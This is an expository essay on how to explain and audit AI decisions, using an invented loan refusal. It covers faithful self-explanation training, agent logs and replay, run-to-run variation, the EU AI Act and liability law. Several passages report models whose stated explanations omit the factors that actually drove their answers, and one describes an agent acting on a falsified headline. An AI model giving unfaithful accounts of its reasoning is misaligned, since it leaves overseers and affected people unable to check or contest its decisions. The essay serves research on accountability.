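Each character's weights for attributes such as ceiling height were random, so common sense was no help in guessing them. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, without showing it the weights. They then used its choices between new options to work out the weights it had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

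The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version of GPT-4o that had not seen the choices. When the researchers trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters and tested it on the other half, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

The improvement carried over to 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own weights is about 0.80.

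A bank could adapt this by using reruns to estimate how much weight its model really gives each factor, then training the model to report those weights. But a choice that depends on five numbers is much simpler than a loan decision that depends on several hundred details, some of which matter only in combination. The researchers also leave open whether GPT-4o introspects in any sense, since learning the choices may only have taught it to give matching reports.

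*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) measures what a model's answers depend on by adding a word or phrase to a question and checking whether the answer changes. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding "secretly" before "stays late" makes the answer "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

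Their measure is the correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned that addition. For example, if additions change the answer in 50 cases out of 100, and the model mentions them in 41 of those cases and in 8 of the 50 where the answer didn't change, the correlation is about 0.66. A model that mentions every addition, or none, gets zero.

The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Supervised training on the right answers taught the models to say yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their decision. But when they had to explain a decision in their own words, they still failed to mention the additions that had mattered, and often gave only a generic account. Reinforcement learning worked better. It rewarded the models whenever what their explanations mentioned matched what had changed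 the answer, and the correlation between the two rose from near zero to as much as 0.664.

A lender that graded its refusal letters against reruns of the decision would be using the same kind of reward.

The result is uncertain. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper gives identical figures for both kinds of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also measured which additions affected the models' decisions before training, but did not repeat the measurement afterwards. The decisions may have changed in the meantime, which could explain part of the gain. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which may avoid false statements but tell a customer less.

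In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the decision-making model fixed and trained a copy of it to explain its decisions. That would suit a bank, because training the explainer could not alter the decisions. In one test, the copy had to predict what the original would answer if a hint were removed from a question. A copy of Qwen3-8B got this exactly right 83% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to predict the same Qwen answers, was right 58% of the time, so it helps if the explainer starts out as the same model. No person had to label the training data, because rerunning the original model without the hint gave the right answers. Li and colleagues still say that in high-stakes cases such explanations "must always be validated" with more rigorous methods.

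A month later, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) described a simpler method in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They hid each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's verdict, and built 50,000 explanations around such words. Some of their models learned to name the word, and others learned to replace it so that the verdict would reverse. The training improved results in most tests but worsened a few. Models trained on one style of explanation also improved at others. Training on correct verdicts without explanations improved faithfulness little or not at all.

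| Study | What the model had to get right | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | The weights of five attributes (GPT-4o) | Correlation of 0.54 | Correlation of 0.74 |
| Cheah and colleagues | Whether to mention an added hint (Llama 3.1 8B) | Correlation near 0 | Correlation of 0.664 |
| Li and colleagues | Its answer without a hint (Qwen3-8B) | 9% | 83% |
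| Doi and colleagues | A one-word edit that reverses its verdict on a text's sentiment (Tulu-2 13B) | 30% | 60% |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that models can learn to explain themselves more accurately, often from examples a computer can generate. But all of these models are small or old, and none was making real decisions about people. Even after training, 40% of the edits in the last row left the verdict unchanged.

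### A factor nobody foresaw

None of the bank's lists would have included the applicant's three months abroad caring for her sister. A vocabulary of 33,000 concepts is more likely to include something close to it. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list with free text. A model describes an image in several sentences, and a separate classifier decides from those sentences alone. If a bank's system worked this way, the description might include "spent three months abroad", and an investigator could delete the phrase and run the decision again. If the description left out her absence, the classifier could still react to a trace of it, such as "irregular spending", without anyone knowing what caused the irregularity.

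Training for self-explanation might cover new factors better, because a model could learn a general habit of reporting whatever mattered. So far, the habit has not generalized well. The models that Cheah and colleagues trained did well on new sets of questions, where the correlation reached 0.691, but poorly on new kinds of influence. Llama, trained on random added words, scored 0.178 on hints about what a teacher believed. Training it on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

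Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained a model to describe what patterns in its internal activity respond to, then tested it on patterns it had not seen. Its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions, against 59 for reusing the description of the most similar known pattern. An investigator could use such a model to describe a pattern nobody had labelled, but she would still have to show that the pattern affected the refusal she was investigating.

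To test how well its model explains unfamiliar kinds of entries, a bank could train it to explain the effects of many different entries, leaving out everything to do with travel, and then compare its explanations of travel entries with reruns. The score would be a rough guide to how far to trust the model's answer about the sister. A regulator could choose the topic to leave out, so that the bank could not prepare for it.

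Machine labelling also changes which data a bank has to collect early. After the complaint, a language model can search thousands of old files and mark every customer who seems to have spent months abroad, even if nobody thought of that label when the bank built its system. The bank can then use the labels to compare decisions or train a probe. Rebuilding the decision model around the new concept would not explain why she was refused, because the rebuilt model did not make that decision. Relabelling also works only for factors that leave a recognisable trace in the files. Age and race may leave traces too faint or misleading to rely on, so a bank that expects questions about them has to record them from the start, at least for a sample of its customers.

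## What must be recorded so that a decision can be examined later?

Labelled data and a separate table of ages will not help the 61-year-old applicant if the bank has discarded the applicant's file or the model that assessed it. A loan officer would probably remember something about the case without trying to. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that society can therefore usually wait for a complaint before deciding whether a person's explanation is worth the trouble. The exceptions are duties to write decisions down. Many medical providers, for example, require doctors to take notes on each visit, although this takes time.

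Before an AI system makes its first decision, its designers have to choose what records it will keep, without knowing which decisions people will dispute. Keeping no records saves storage and protects customers' privacy, but it leaves an investigator with nothing to examine.

### What an adequate record contains

Suppose the bank uses an AI agent to assess loan applications. A language model reads the application, fetches a report from a credit agency, looks up the bank's lending policy, runs an affordability calculator and recommends refusing the loan. A loan officer approves the recommendation. The bank would need to keep six things.

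| Item | Example | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | The application and the credit report, with the time each arrived | Did the agency list one of her debts twice? |
| Model version and settings | The exact model, its instructions and its sampling settings | Did the same system judge her younger colleague? |
| Retrieved material | The page of the lending policy that the agent read | Did the agent apply a policy that the bank had already replaced? |
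| Intermediate steps | Each call to the agency or the calculator, with what the agent sent and received | Did the agent look up the right person and enter her income correctly? |
| Output | The score, the cut-off, the recommendation and the letter | How close was she to getting the loan, and does the letter match the result? |
| Human approval | Who approved the refusal, when, and what they had looked at | Did anyone really review her case? |

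The entry on human approval can determine which law applies, because the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and California's regulations both depend on how much a person contributed. A name and a time are not enough to establish that contribution. If the log also shows that the officer approved sixty refusals in ten minutes, she can hardly have studied them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegate and oversee work.

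Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of AI agents that trade shares, propose a similar record and fill it in for an invented trade. On the first day, a falsified headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent, which stores the belief that the outlook for the chipmaker Nvidia is positive. On the fifth day it orders 1,000 shares. The record of that order contains:

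- the headline, with its source and time of arrival;
- the stored belief and the date the agent formed it;
- the model version, prompt template and sampling settings;
- the agent's stated reason and its confidence, 90%;
- the order itself, a check against the agent's limit of 3,000 shares, and the approval of the head of the trading desk;
- the broker's confirmation, which shows that only 800 of the 1,000 shares were bought;
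- the result of running the decision again.

Only the stated reason depends on the agent's own account, and Ren and colleagues treat it as a claim to test. The broker's confirmation is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the firm. It shows that the agent owns 2,800 shares when its own books list 3,000.

The record also links the order to the belief and the belief to the headline. A reviewer who learns that the headline was false can trace both orders that relied on it and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. With similar links, a bank could find every refusal that relied on a faulty credit report, including those of customers who never complained.

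Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in published studies of trading agents: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose or authorisation, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of the five. One person coded the studies, often from summaries. The survey covers research systems, so it does not show how well banks keep records, but it does mean that a bank has few complete examples to copy.

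### Playing a decision back and running it again

*A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017), published in the same year as the Harvard report, proposed using such records to explain decisions. It called for systems that could record the computation behind a decision, replay it faithfully, and then replay it with altered inputs to find what had caused the result. For instance, if a video security system raised a false alarm, an engineer could mask parts of the picture until the alarm stopped.

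*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that can either play back a recorded run or run the model again. It stores every event in a run, including each request to a language model and the model's response. During playback, the software reads the stored responses instead of calling the model, so the run comes out the same every time, even if the model would now answer differently.

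Playback would let the bank show which documents its agent read, in what order, and what the model returned at each step. It could not show whether the applicant would have got the loan without her spending at garden centres, because the log only contains the model's responses to a file that includes that spending. To find that out, the bank has to remove the spending from the file and run the model again.

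Nakajima's software does this by copying a run up to a chosen step, changing something and continuing with live calls. In a run of 200 steps, an investigator who changes a setting at step 150 has to rerun only the steps from there on. This would save little in the applicant's case, because the agent read her spending at the start and almost everything after that would have to run again. Nakajima demonstrates the design on a sample investment-research task with 671 logged events, but has not tested it in a dispute.

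Rerunning a decision months later can go wrong in several ways. First, the supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model.

Random sampling can lead an unchanged model to different decisions on the same case. If an agent refuses an application 90% of the time and accepts it 10% of the time, the chance that *k* independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A bank that reran the case three times would probably see no variation and might wrongly conclude that the refusal had been certain. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling, can help, but a hosted service may still produce different results.

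Outside tools and data also change. If the agent calls the credit agency again, it will receive a report of current debts. The bank can avoid this by saving the original report and supplying it in the rerun. But an agent working from an altered file may make requests it did not make the first time, so the bank needs a rule for requests that have no saved answer.

### How often agents repeat themselves

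*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of AI agents on two invented tasks with simulated tools and up to 50 cases each. One task was to assess alerts about suspicious transactions, and the other was to deal with faulty financial data, such as a negative price. The table gives the share of cases on which every run agreed, for five of the twelve combinations of model and task.

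| Model | Task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Alerts | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Alerts | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Faulty data | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Faulty data | 3 | 64% | 20% |

Some of the variation is harmless, since two independent lookups can happen in either order, but some might matter. In the negative-price case, Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. Conversely, in three of the alert cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

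Newer models still vary between runs. In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases and also compared what the agents sent to each tool and what they got back. Each score is the average share of runs that match the most common result, so with three runs it cannot fall below 33%. The two models scored 95% and 94% for decisions, but 52% and 45% for the full sequence of steps.

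Exact matching exaggerates the differences because it counts two wordings of the same message as different steps. But in one case, Claude Sonnet 5 found a record of 50 earlier cases in two runs and no history in the other, where it used a different search term. It made the same decision in all three runs.

If the bank's agent refuses the applicant again, it may have taken different steps to reach that decision. Unless the bank kept a record of the original steps, an investigator can't compare the two sets to check whether the evidence was the same.

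### When the log itself is wrong

Khatchadourian also describes three faults in the software that recorded the earlier runs. Each would be serious in a lender's records.

- If the software could not find a permitted decision in the model's answer, it recorded a default ("investigate" or "quarantine") and did not mark it as a default. A bank with this fault could have a refusal on file that its model never made.
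- The logs gave the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as zero for the Claude models. The software had never sent that setting, so those models ran on their supplier's default.
- When a case produced different decisions in different runs, the software rewrote its logs and left the tools' outputs blank. These are the cases an investigator would most want to examine.

Repeating a decision does not reveal such faults. In a separate experiment, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs and deleted either the first tool call or every tool call. The records still matched each other perfectly because the same entries were missing from each. A format check passed them all, and a check for tools that the task required caught only half.

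Comparing the records with a second log, written by the part of the program that ran the tools, revealed every deletion. Both logs came from the same program, so the comparison would have missed any event that neither recorded. A bank could get a more independent check by comparing its log with the credit agency's list of enquiries.

Somebody may also change a log on purpose. Ren and colleagues regard any record that an agent can rewrite as the agent's own account, however detailed. They point to an American rule that requires firms that trade securities to store electronic records in a form nobody can overwrite, or to keep a trail from which they can recreate the original. No such rule specifically covers a bank's AI agent, but the bank could use the same kind of storage.

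### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act cover the logs of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's credit. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. *Article 19* (activemind.legal) requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) puts a similar duty on deployers. The EU has postponed all three articles to 2 December 2027.

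These duties are limited. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and monitor it in use. It does not include explaining a decision to the person affected among these purposes. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the data that led to a match, and who verified the result. For a credit system, the log must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which a lender could interpret broadly or narrowly. Ren and colleagues note that the Act does not settle whether prompts, retrieved documents and a model's reasoning belong in the log.

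Six months is also short. If an employer's ranking tool rejects someone in January 2028 and she hears in August that the employer interviewed only younger people, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log in July. Banks probably have to keep their logs longer, because the Act makes financial institutions store them with the documents that financial law already requires. In the United States, Regulation B generally makes lenders keep a consumer's application and the recorded information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision.

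### Keeping records and deleting them

A good record of the decision to refuse the applicant would contain several hundred details of her spending, which a thief could also use. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

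The conflict is limited. The GDPR's right to have data deleted does not apply where an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to deal with legal claims. A person who needs her data for a claim can also ask an organisation to keep it after the organisation itself no longer needs it. The applicant could therefore ask the bank to preserve her file, if she asked in time. But most refused customers never complain, and the bank cannot tell in advance which of them will.

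A bank could reasonably keep every full record for as long as customers can bring a claim, restrict who may open it, and then delete it. It could keep the model for longer, since the model usually contains little or nothing about any one customer. If the applicant complained after the bank had deleted her file, she could supply her old bank statements and ask the bank to run them through the stored model. The credit report from the day of the decision would be missing unless she had a copy.

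### When a supplier holds the evidence

An organisation that must explain an AI decision may never have had the evidence to do so. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) describes an AI decision as the product of a chain of models, data sources, software and people, often controlled by different companies. A company that connects its software to an AI service often logs the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. Lenders who relied on SCHUFA's credit scores also lacked the evidence to explain their decisions.

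The AI Act only partly fixes this. Providers and deployers must each keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the bank buys its loan agent from a software firm, which rents a language model from a third company, the bank has no duty under Article 26 to keep logs that only the others can reach. The software firm may not control the model company's logs either. But the bank must still explain the refusal under the Consumer Credit Directive.

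The bank can most easily solve this before it signs the contract. It could require its suppliers to attach the exact model version to every output, announce changes in advance, keep the logs for as long as customers can complain, and rerun old decisions on request. A large supplier may refuse to keep an outdated model available for years. The bank could then choose a model it can download and store, even if it is somewhat less capable.

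### Proving that the bank followed its rule

A bank that stores everything may still refuse to show its model to customers, who then have to trust that it applied the same rule to all of them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposes using cryptography to prove that the rule was the same for everyone without disclosing it.

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes a commitment, *c* = *H*(*R*, *k*). Here *R* is its rule, *k* is a long random number that it keeps secret, and *H* is a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out the rule from the code or find a different rule that gives the same code.
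2. The bank runs the applicant's data, *x*, through the rule and tells her the result, *y*.
3. It also sends her a zero-knowledge proof, a file that convinces her software that a statement is true without revealing why. The statement is that the bank knows an *R* and a *k* for which *H*(*R*, *k*) = *c* and *R*(*x*) = *y*.

The commitment works like a sealed envelope that the bank handed over in advance, so the bank can't invent a new rule after a complaint or secretly apply a harsher one to a single customer. If the applicant and her younger colleague each received a valid proof for the same *c*, they would know that the bank had applied the same rule to both. The bank could also confirm the counterfactual claim in her letter by changing her income in *x* to £45,000 and proving that *R* then returns an approval.

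Such proofs take far more computing than the decision itself, but researchers have extended them to large models. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is too slow for every chatbot reply but might be acceptable for a disputed loan. An agent that calls its model many times would need a proof for each call. If the model samples at random, the bank must also commit to the source of randomness, or it could rerun the model until it got the answer it wanted.

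Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, applied zero-knowledge proofs to explanations, using versions of LIME on neural networks and random forests. A bank could use this to prove that it had calculated an explanation from its committed model by an agreed procedure. That would stop the bank from trying different settings until the explanation looked harmless, but it would not make LIME's explanations more informative.

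A valid proof shows only that the bank followed the rule it had committed to. The proof would still be valid if that rule counted garden centres against customers, or if the credit agency had listed one of the applicant's debts twice. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare such guarantees to a lottery, which people can accept as fair because it followed a set process, although no one can fully explain why a particular number came up. They think these guarantees suit problems that people can define completely in advance, which is possible for few real decisions.

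One of Khatchadourian's tests shows that a consistent system can still be wrong. The task's rule required an agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more between two accounts. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B chose "investigate" in all three runs. A zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that the model produced that answer each time, but somebody had to compare the answer with the rule to discover the mistake.

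## What should happen when no adequate explanation can be given?

Even a well-prepared bank will sometimes be unable to explain a refusal. It may have lost the 61-year-old applicant's file, its supplier may have withdrawn the model, or nobody may have recorded the factor she asks about. Unless the law provides otherwise, this puts her at a disadvantage, because a person who brings a claim normally has to prove it. The bank would then benefit from its own poor records, since missing logs make her claim harder to prove.

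Courts and legislators can shift that cost in several ways, which give designers different reasons to prepare.

| Response | Who bears the cost | What it encourages beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The court assumes that lost evidence would have helped the other side | The party that lost it | Keeping existing records |
| A penalty for poor record-keeping | The record-keeper, even if its decision was right | Creating records as well as keeping them |
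| A legal presumption that a product was defective | The manufacturer, unless it can prove otherwise | Testing and logging the product thoroughly |
| A ban on public bodies using systems they cannot explain | The agency, and people who would have got faster decisions | Buying systems that officials understand |
| A substitute measure that both sides accept | Both sides | Very little |
| A new decision by a person | The deployer, which pays the reviewers | Avoiding appeals |

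### Lost records and records that never existed

Courts dealt with missing evidence long before AI. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to two existing remedies: drawing an inference against the party that could have supplied the information, and making organisations liable for unreasonable record-keeping.

The first remedy, called an adverse inference, suits a case in which a bank deletes the applicant's file a week after she complains. A court can assume that the file would have supported her. In American federal courts, however, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has since 2015 allowed this inference about lost electronic information only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. If the bank was merely careless, the judge can order only milder measures.

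Some invented figures show how much the intent requirement matters. Suppose it costs the bank 50p to store a file, one refusal in 2,000 leads to a claim, and losing a claim costs £4,000. If the bank lost every case in which the file was missing, discarding a file would cost it £2 on average, so it would keep them all. If applicants could prove intent in only one case in ten, the average cost would fall to 20p, and discarding the files would be cheaper than storing them.

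An adverse inference is harder to justify when the record never existed. If the bank has customers' dates of birth from identity checks but refuses to compare its decisions by age, a court could reasonably hold the refusal against it. It would be unfair to draw the same inference over race, which American lenders generally may not ask about, or over the applicant's three months abroad with her sister, which nobody could have expected the bank to label.

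If courts draw adverse inferences only when a bank loses records, the bank also has a reason not to create them. Liability for poor record-keeping removes that reason, but damages for a missing log are hard to calculate. If the log would have given the applicant a 40% chance of winning £5,000, a court might award her £2,000, but nobody can estimate the 40% without the log. California's Supreme Court refused in 1998 to let people sue an opponent separately for destroying evidence, partly because courts already had other ways to punish it. A fixed legal duty to keep certain records, with a fine for breaking it, avoids having to value each missing one.

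### Shifting the burden of proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), shifts more of the cost to manufacturers. It holds them liable for defective products even if they were careful, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones.

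Suppose an insulin pump uses an AI system to choose doses, and a patient collapses after receiving too much. Her claim could go like this:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets.
2. The judge can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate.
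3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It does the same if the patient shows that the pump obviously malfunctioned, or that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause such injuries.
5. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is *likely*. The court then presumes it.
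6. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The second step comes close to requiring an explanation after the fact. The directive's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), say the evidence can include documents that the manufacturer must create by "compiling or classifying the available evidence". A judge might therefore order the manufacturer to sort past doses by a factor that first came up in the lawsuit. But the recital covers only available evidence, so it does not clearly require the manufacturer to collect new training data or rerun the model.

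A manufacturer that logged nothing has nothing to disclose, so it might escape the presumption for withholding evidence. The recitals partly close this gap by treating a failure to keep legally required logs as a breach of a safety rule, which leads to a presumption of defect. The fifth step may help where no law required a log. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works, or how its workings make her case harder to prove. If the manufacturer cannot explain the dose either, it may be unable to rebut the presumption.

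None of this helps the refused loan applicant. The directive covers only:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

The recitals add that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will likewise be liable for injuries their agents cause to people, but not for money the agents lose.

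In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in claims about harm from AI, including discrimination in hiring. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. However, the Act's right to an explanation would not give the applicant any compensation.

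Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and many were slow. Lithuania adopted its act in June and Croatia in July, according to Baird (2026), who counted twelve other countries with draft legislation in September. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had only a ministry's draft five days before the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain as having made no known public progress. As with the Consumer Credit Directive, people in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to wait for its national law.

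The EU's new Product Liability Directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or looser rules, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts differed on how much a party must disclose. Lawsuits over the same product could therefore produce different evidence in different countries.

### When a public body cannot explain its system

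The law can bar an organisation from using a system it cannot explain, instead of deciding who pays after a failure. The CFPB took this position on lenders in a 2022 circular, which it has since withdrawn. France's Constitutional Council applied the idea to public authorities in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018.

The Council was reviewing a law that let authorities make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Opponents argued that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so that officials would no longer know which rules had produced a decision. The Council upheld the law, but only because of its safeguards:

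- The authority must define the algorithm's rules and criteria in advance.
- It must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main characteristics. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not base decisions solely on that algorithm.
- People must be able to appeal to the authority, which then has to decide without relying solely on the algorithm. If they go to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
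- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The Council then ruled that the authority may not base a decision solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This is because the authority must control the algorithm and how it changes, so that it can explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them.

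This does not ban machine learning. A benefits office could let a model learn from new cases each month if officials checked and approved every update before using it. A model that stops learning before the office starts using it also does not revise its own rules, but the Council did not say whether patterns learned from data count as rules the authority defined in advance. The restriction also covers only decisions based *solely* on an algorithm, so an office could try to avoid it by having an official approve each result without studying it.

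Under the GDPR, a court or authority weighs a company's trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation. Under the French decision, an authority cannot fully automate its decisions if secrecy prevents it from explaining its algorithm. This gives suppliers a clear reason to disclose how their systems work, since a supplier that insists on secrecy may lose the contract. People who need a quick answer may also have to wait longer for an official to decide.

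### A substitute measure or a new decision

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also suggest that the two sides could agree on a proxy, perhaps through a third party. The applicant and her bank might agree to treat customers who buy pensioners' travel cards as older people, then compare refusal rates. They should choose the proxy before either sees the results, or each will favour whichever one helps its case. The applicant also needs independent advice, because the bank knows its data far better than she does. The agreement does not bind the next customer who complains, so it gives the bank little reason to prepare.

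A new decision by a person can solve the applicant's practical problem even if nobody explains the first one. The GDPR entitles people to human intervention in many automated decisions, and California's rules provide for human appeals. A loan officer could assess the applicant's income and debts without seeing the model's recommendation or her spending at garden centres. An officer who saw the recommendation first might simply follow it.

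But the applicant would still not know why she had been refused, and the bank would keep refusing other older customers. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a year, 2% of them appeal, and each review costs £40, reviews cost only £8,000 a year, which may be much cheaper than finding and fixing the fault. A deployer that offers human review should therefore also have to report how often reviewers reverse the model's decisions, and for which groups.

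### Statistics can reveal a pattern without settling one case

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe statistical evidence and theoretical guarantees as alternatives to explanation. Statistics can show how well a system performs overall without explaining any single decision. For example, they might show that an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, or that a diagnostic tool reduces deaths. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in data about many people.

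Suppose the bank refuses 120 of 400 older customers and 80 of 400 younger ones with similar incomes and debts, a gap too large to put down to chance. At the younger customers' rate, the bank would have refused only 80 of the older ones, 40 fewer than it did. The applicant is one of the 120, but these figures cannot show whether she would otherwise have got a loan.

They do not even give her a one-in-three chance. The spending patterns that hurt some older customers may have helped others. If they helped 20 older customers get loans that the bank would otherwise have refused, they must have cost 60 others a loan, because 80 − 20 + 60 = 120. In that case, half of the 120 refusals were due to the patterns. If *r*₁ is the refusal rate for older customers and *r*₀ the rate for younger ones, and the two groups are otherwise comparable, the share of older customers' refusals due to the difference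 in treatment lies between:

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁ and the smaller of 1 and (1 − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁

If a bank refuses 30% of older customers and 20% of younger ones, the share of refused older customers who were refused because of their age could be anything from a third to all of them. A civil court that asks whether the applicant was more likely than not refused a loan because of her age cannot answer from these figures alone. The lower limit exceeds a half only if the bank refuses older customers more than twice as often as younger ones. Even then, it is an average, and it does not apply to the applicant if her debts were so high that the bank would have refused her at any age. Rerunning the applicant's own file with a younger age would give better evidence about her case than the records of another thousand customers.

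Statistics can still support a remedy for the whole group. A regulator could order the bank to correct the model and reconsider all 120 refusals. It could also make the bank pay compensation for 40 lost loans, divided among the 120 people, although some would get too much and others too little.

Courts can also require a decision-maker to give an explanation on the basis of statistics. Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, under American law, figures showing that a process disproportionately excluded a race or gender could be enough to shift the burden of explanation in jury selection, employment and housing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 1989 in a case about pay at Danfoss, a Danish company. If a pay system is completely opaque and women in a fairly large group earn less on average than men, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. In 2012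 the Court added, in a case brought by Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant, that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can help establish a presumption of discrimination.

Those two rulings are about employment, so the refused borrower cannot simply rely on them, but they are still a good model for AI decisions. A statistical gap may have an innocent cause, and an opaque system may be fair. But when an organisation has both a large gap and a system it cannot explain, it is reasonable to make the organisation prove the gap is lawful.

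Statistics work best when people agree on what counts as a bad outcome and can tolerate some occurring first. In the loan example, the bank had to refuse 120 older customers before anyone could measure the gap. That may be acceptable for small loans, but not for insulin pumps, where patients would be harmed before anyone found the fault.

### What a formal guarantee can cover

A theoretical guarantee can rule out some faults before a system makes its first decision. People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved some of its properties, and a voting system can provably follow an agreed counting method.

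A loan decision is too hard to define completely, but a bank could still guarantee some properties of its model. For example, it could choose a type of model in which a higher income never lowers a customer's score if everything else stays the same. No customer would then need an explanation of why a pay rise alone had lowered her score.

Fairness to older customers is much harder to guarantee, because somebody first has to define it. The definition could require equal refusal rates for every age group, equal rates among people with the same income, or equal rates among people who would repay. These definitions can conflict if age groups differ in income or in how often they repay. A proof can show that the model meets one definition, but people still have to decide whether that definition is the right one. In the loan example, a guarantee about income, regular statistics by age, and an explanation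 for each refused customer would each catch faults that the others miss.

### Objections to strict duties

Strict explanation duties can hurt small companies, because much of the work costs about the same however many customers a company has. If an explanation system costs £200,000 to build, a lender that makes 2,000 decisions pays £100 for each, while one that makes two million pays 10p. Doshi-Velez and colleagues take this concern seriously and would not require explanations for low-risk decisions. For example, a company might not build a smart toaster if the toaster had to explain why the bread is ready.

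A refused loan matters to the customer, and she loses just as much when the lender is small. Small lenders could share the cost of providing explanations by buying explanation systems from specialist firms. The Product Liability Directive offers another way to protect small businesses. It allows a manufacturer that uses a small company's software in a product to agree not to reclaim compensation from that company if the software proves defective. The injured person keeps all her rights, and the manufacturer bears the cost.

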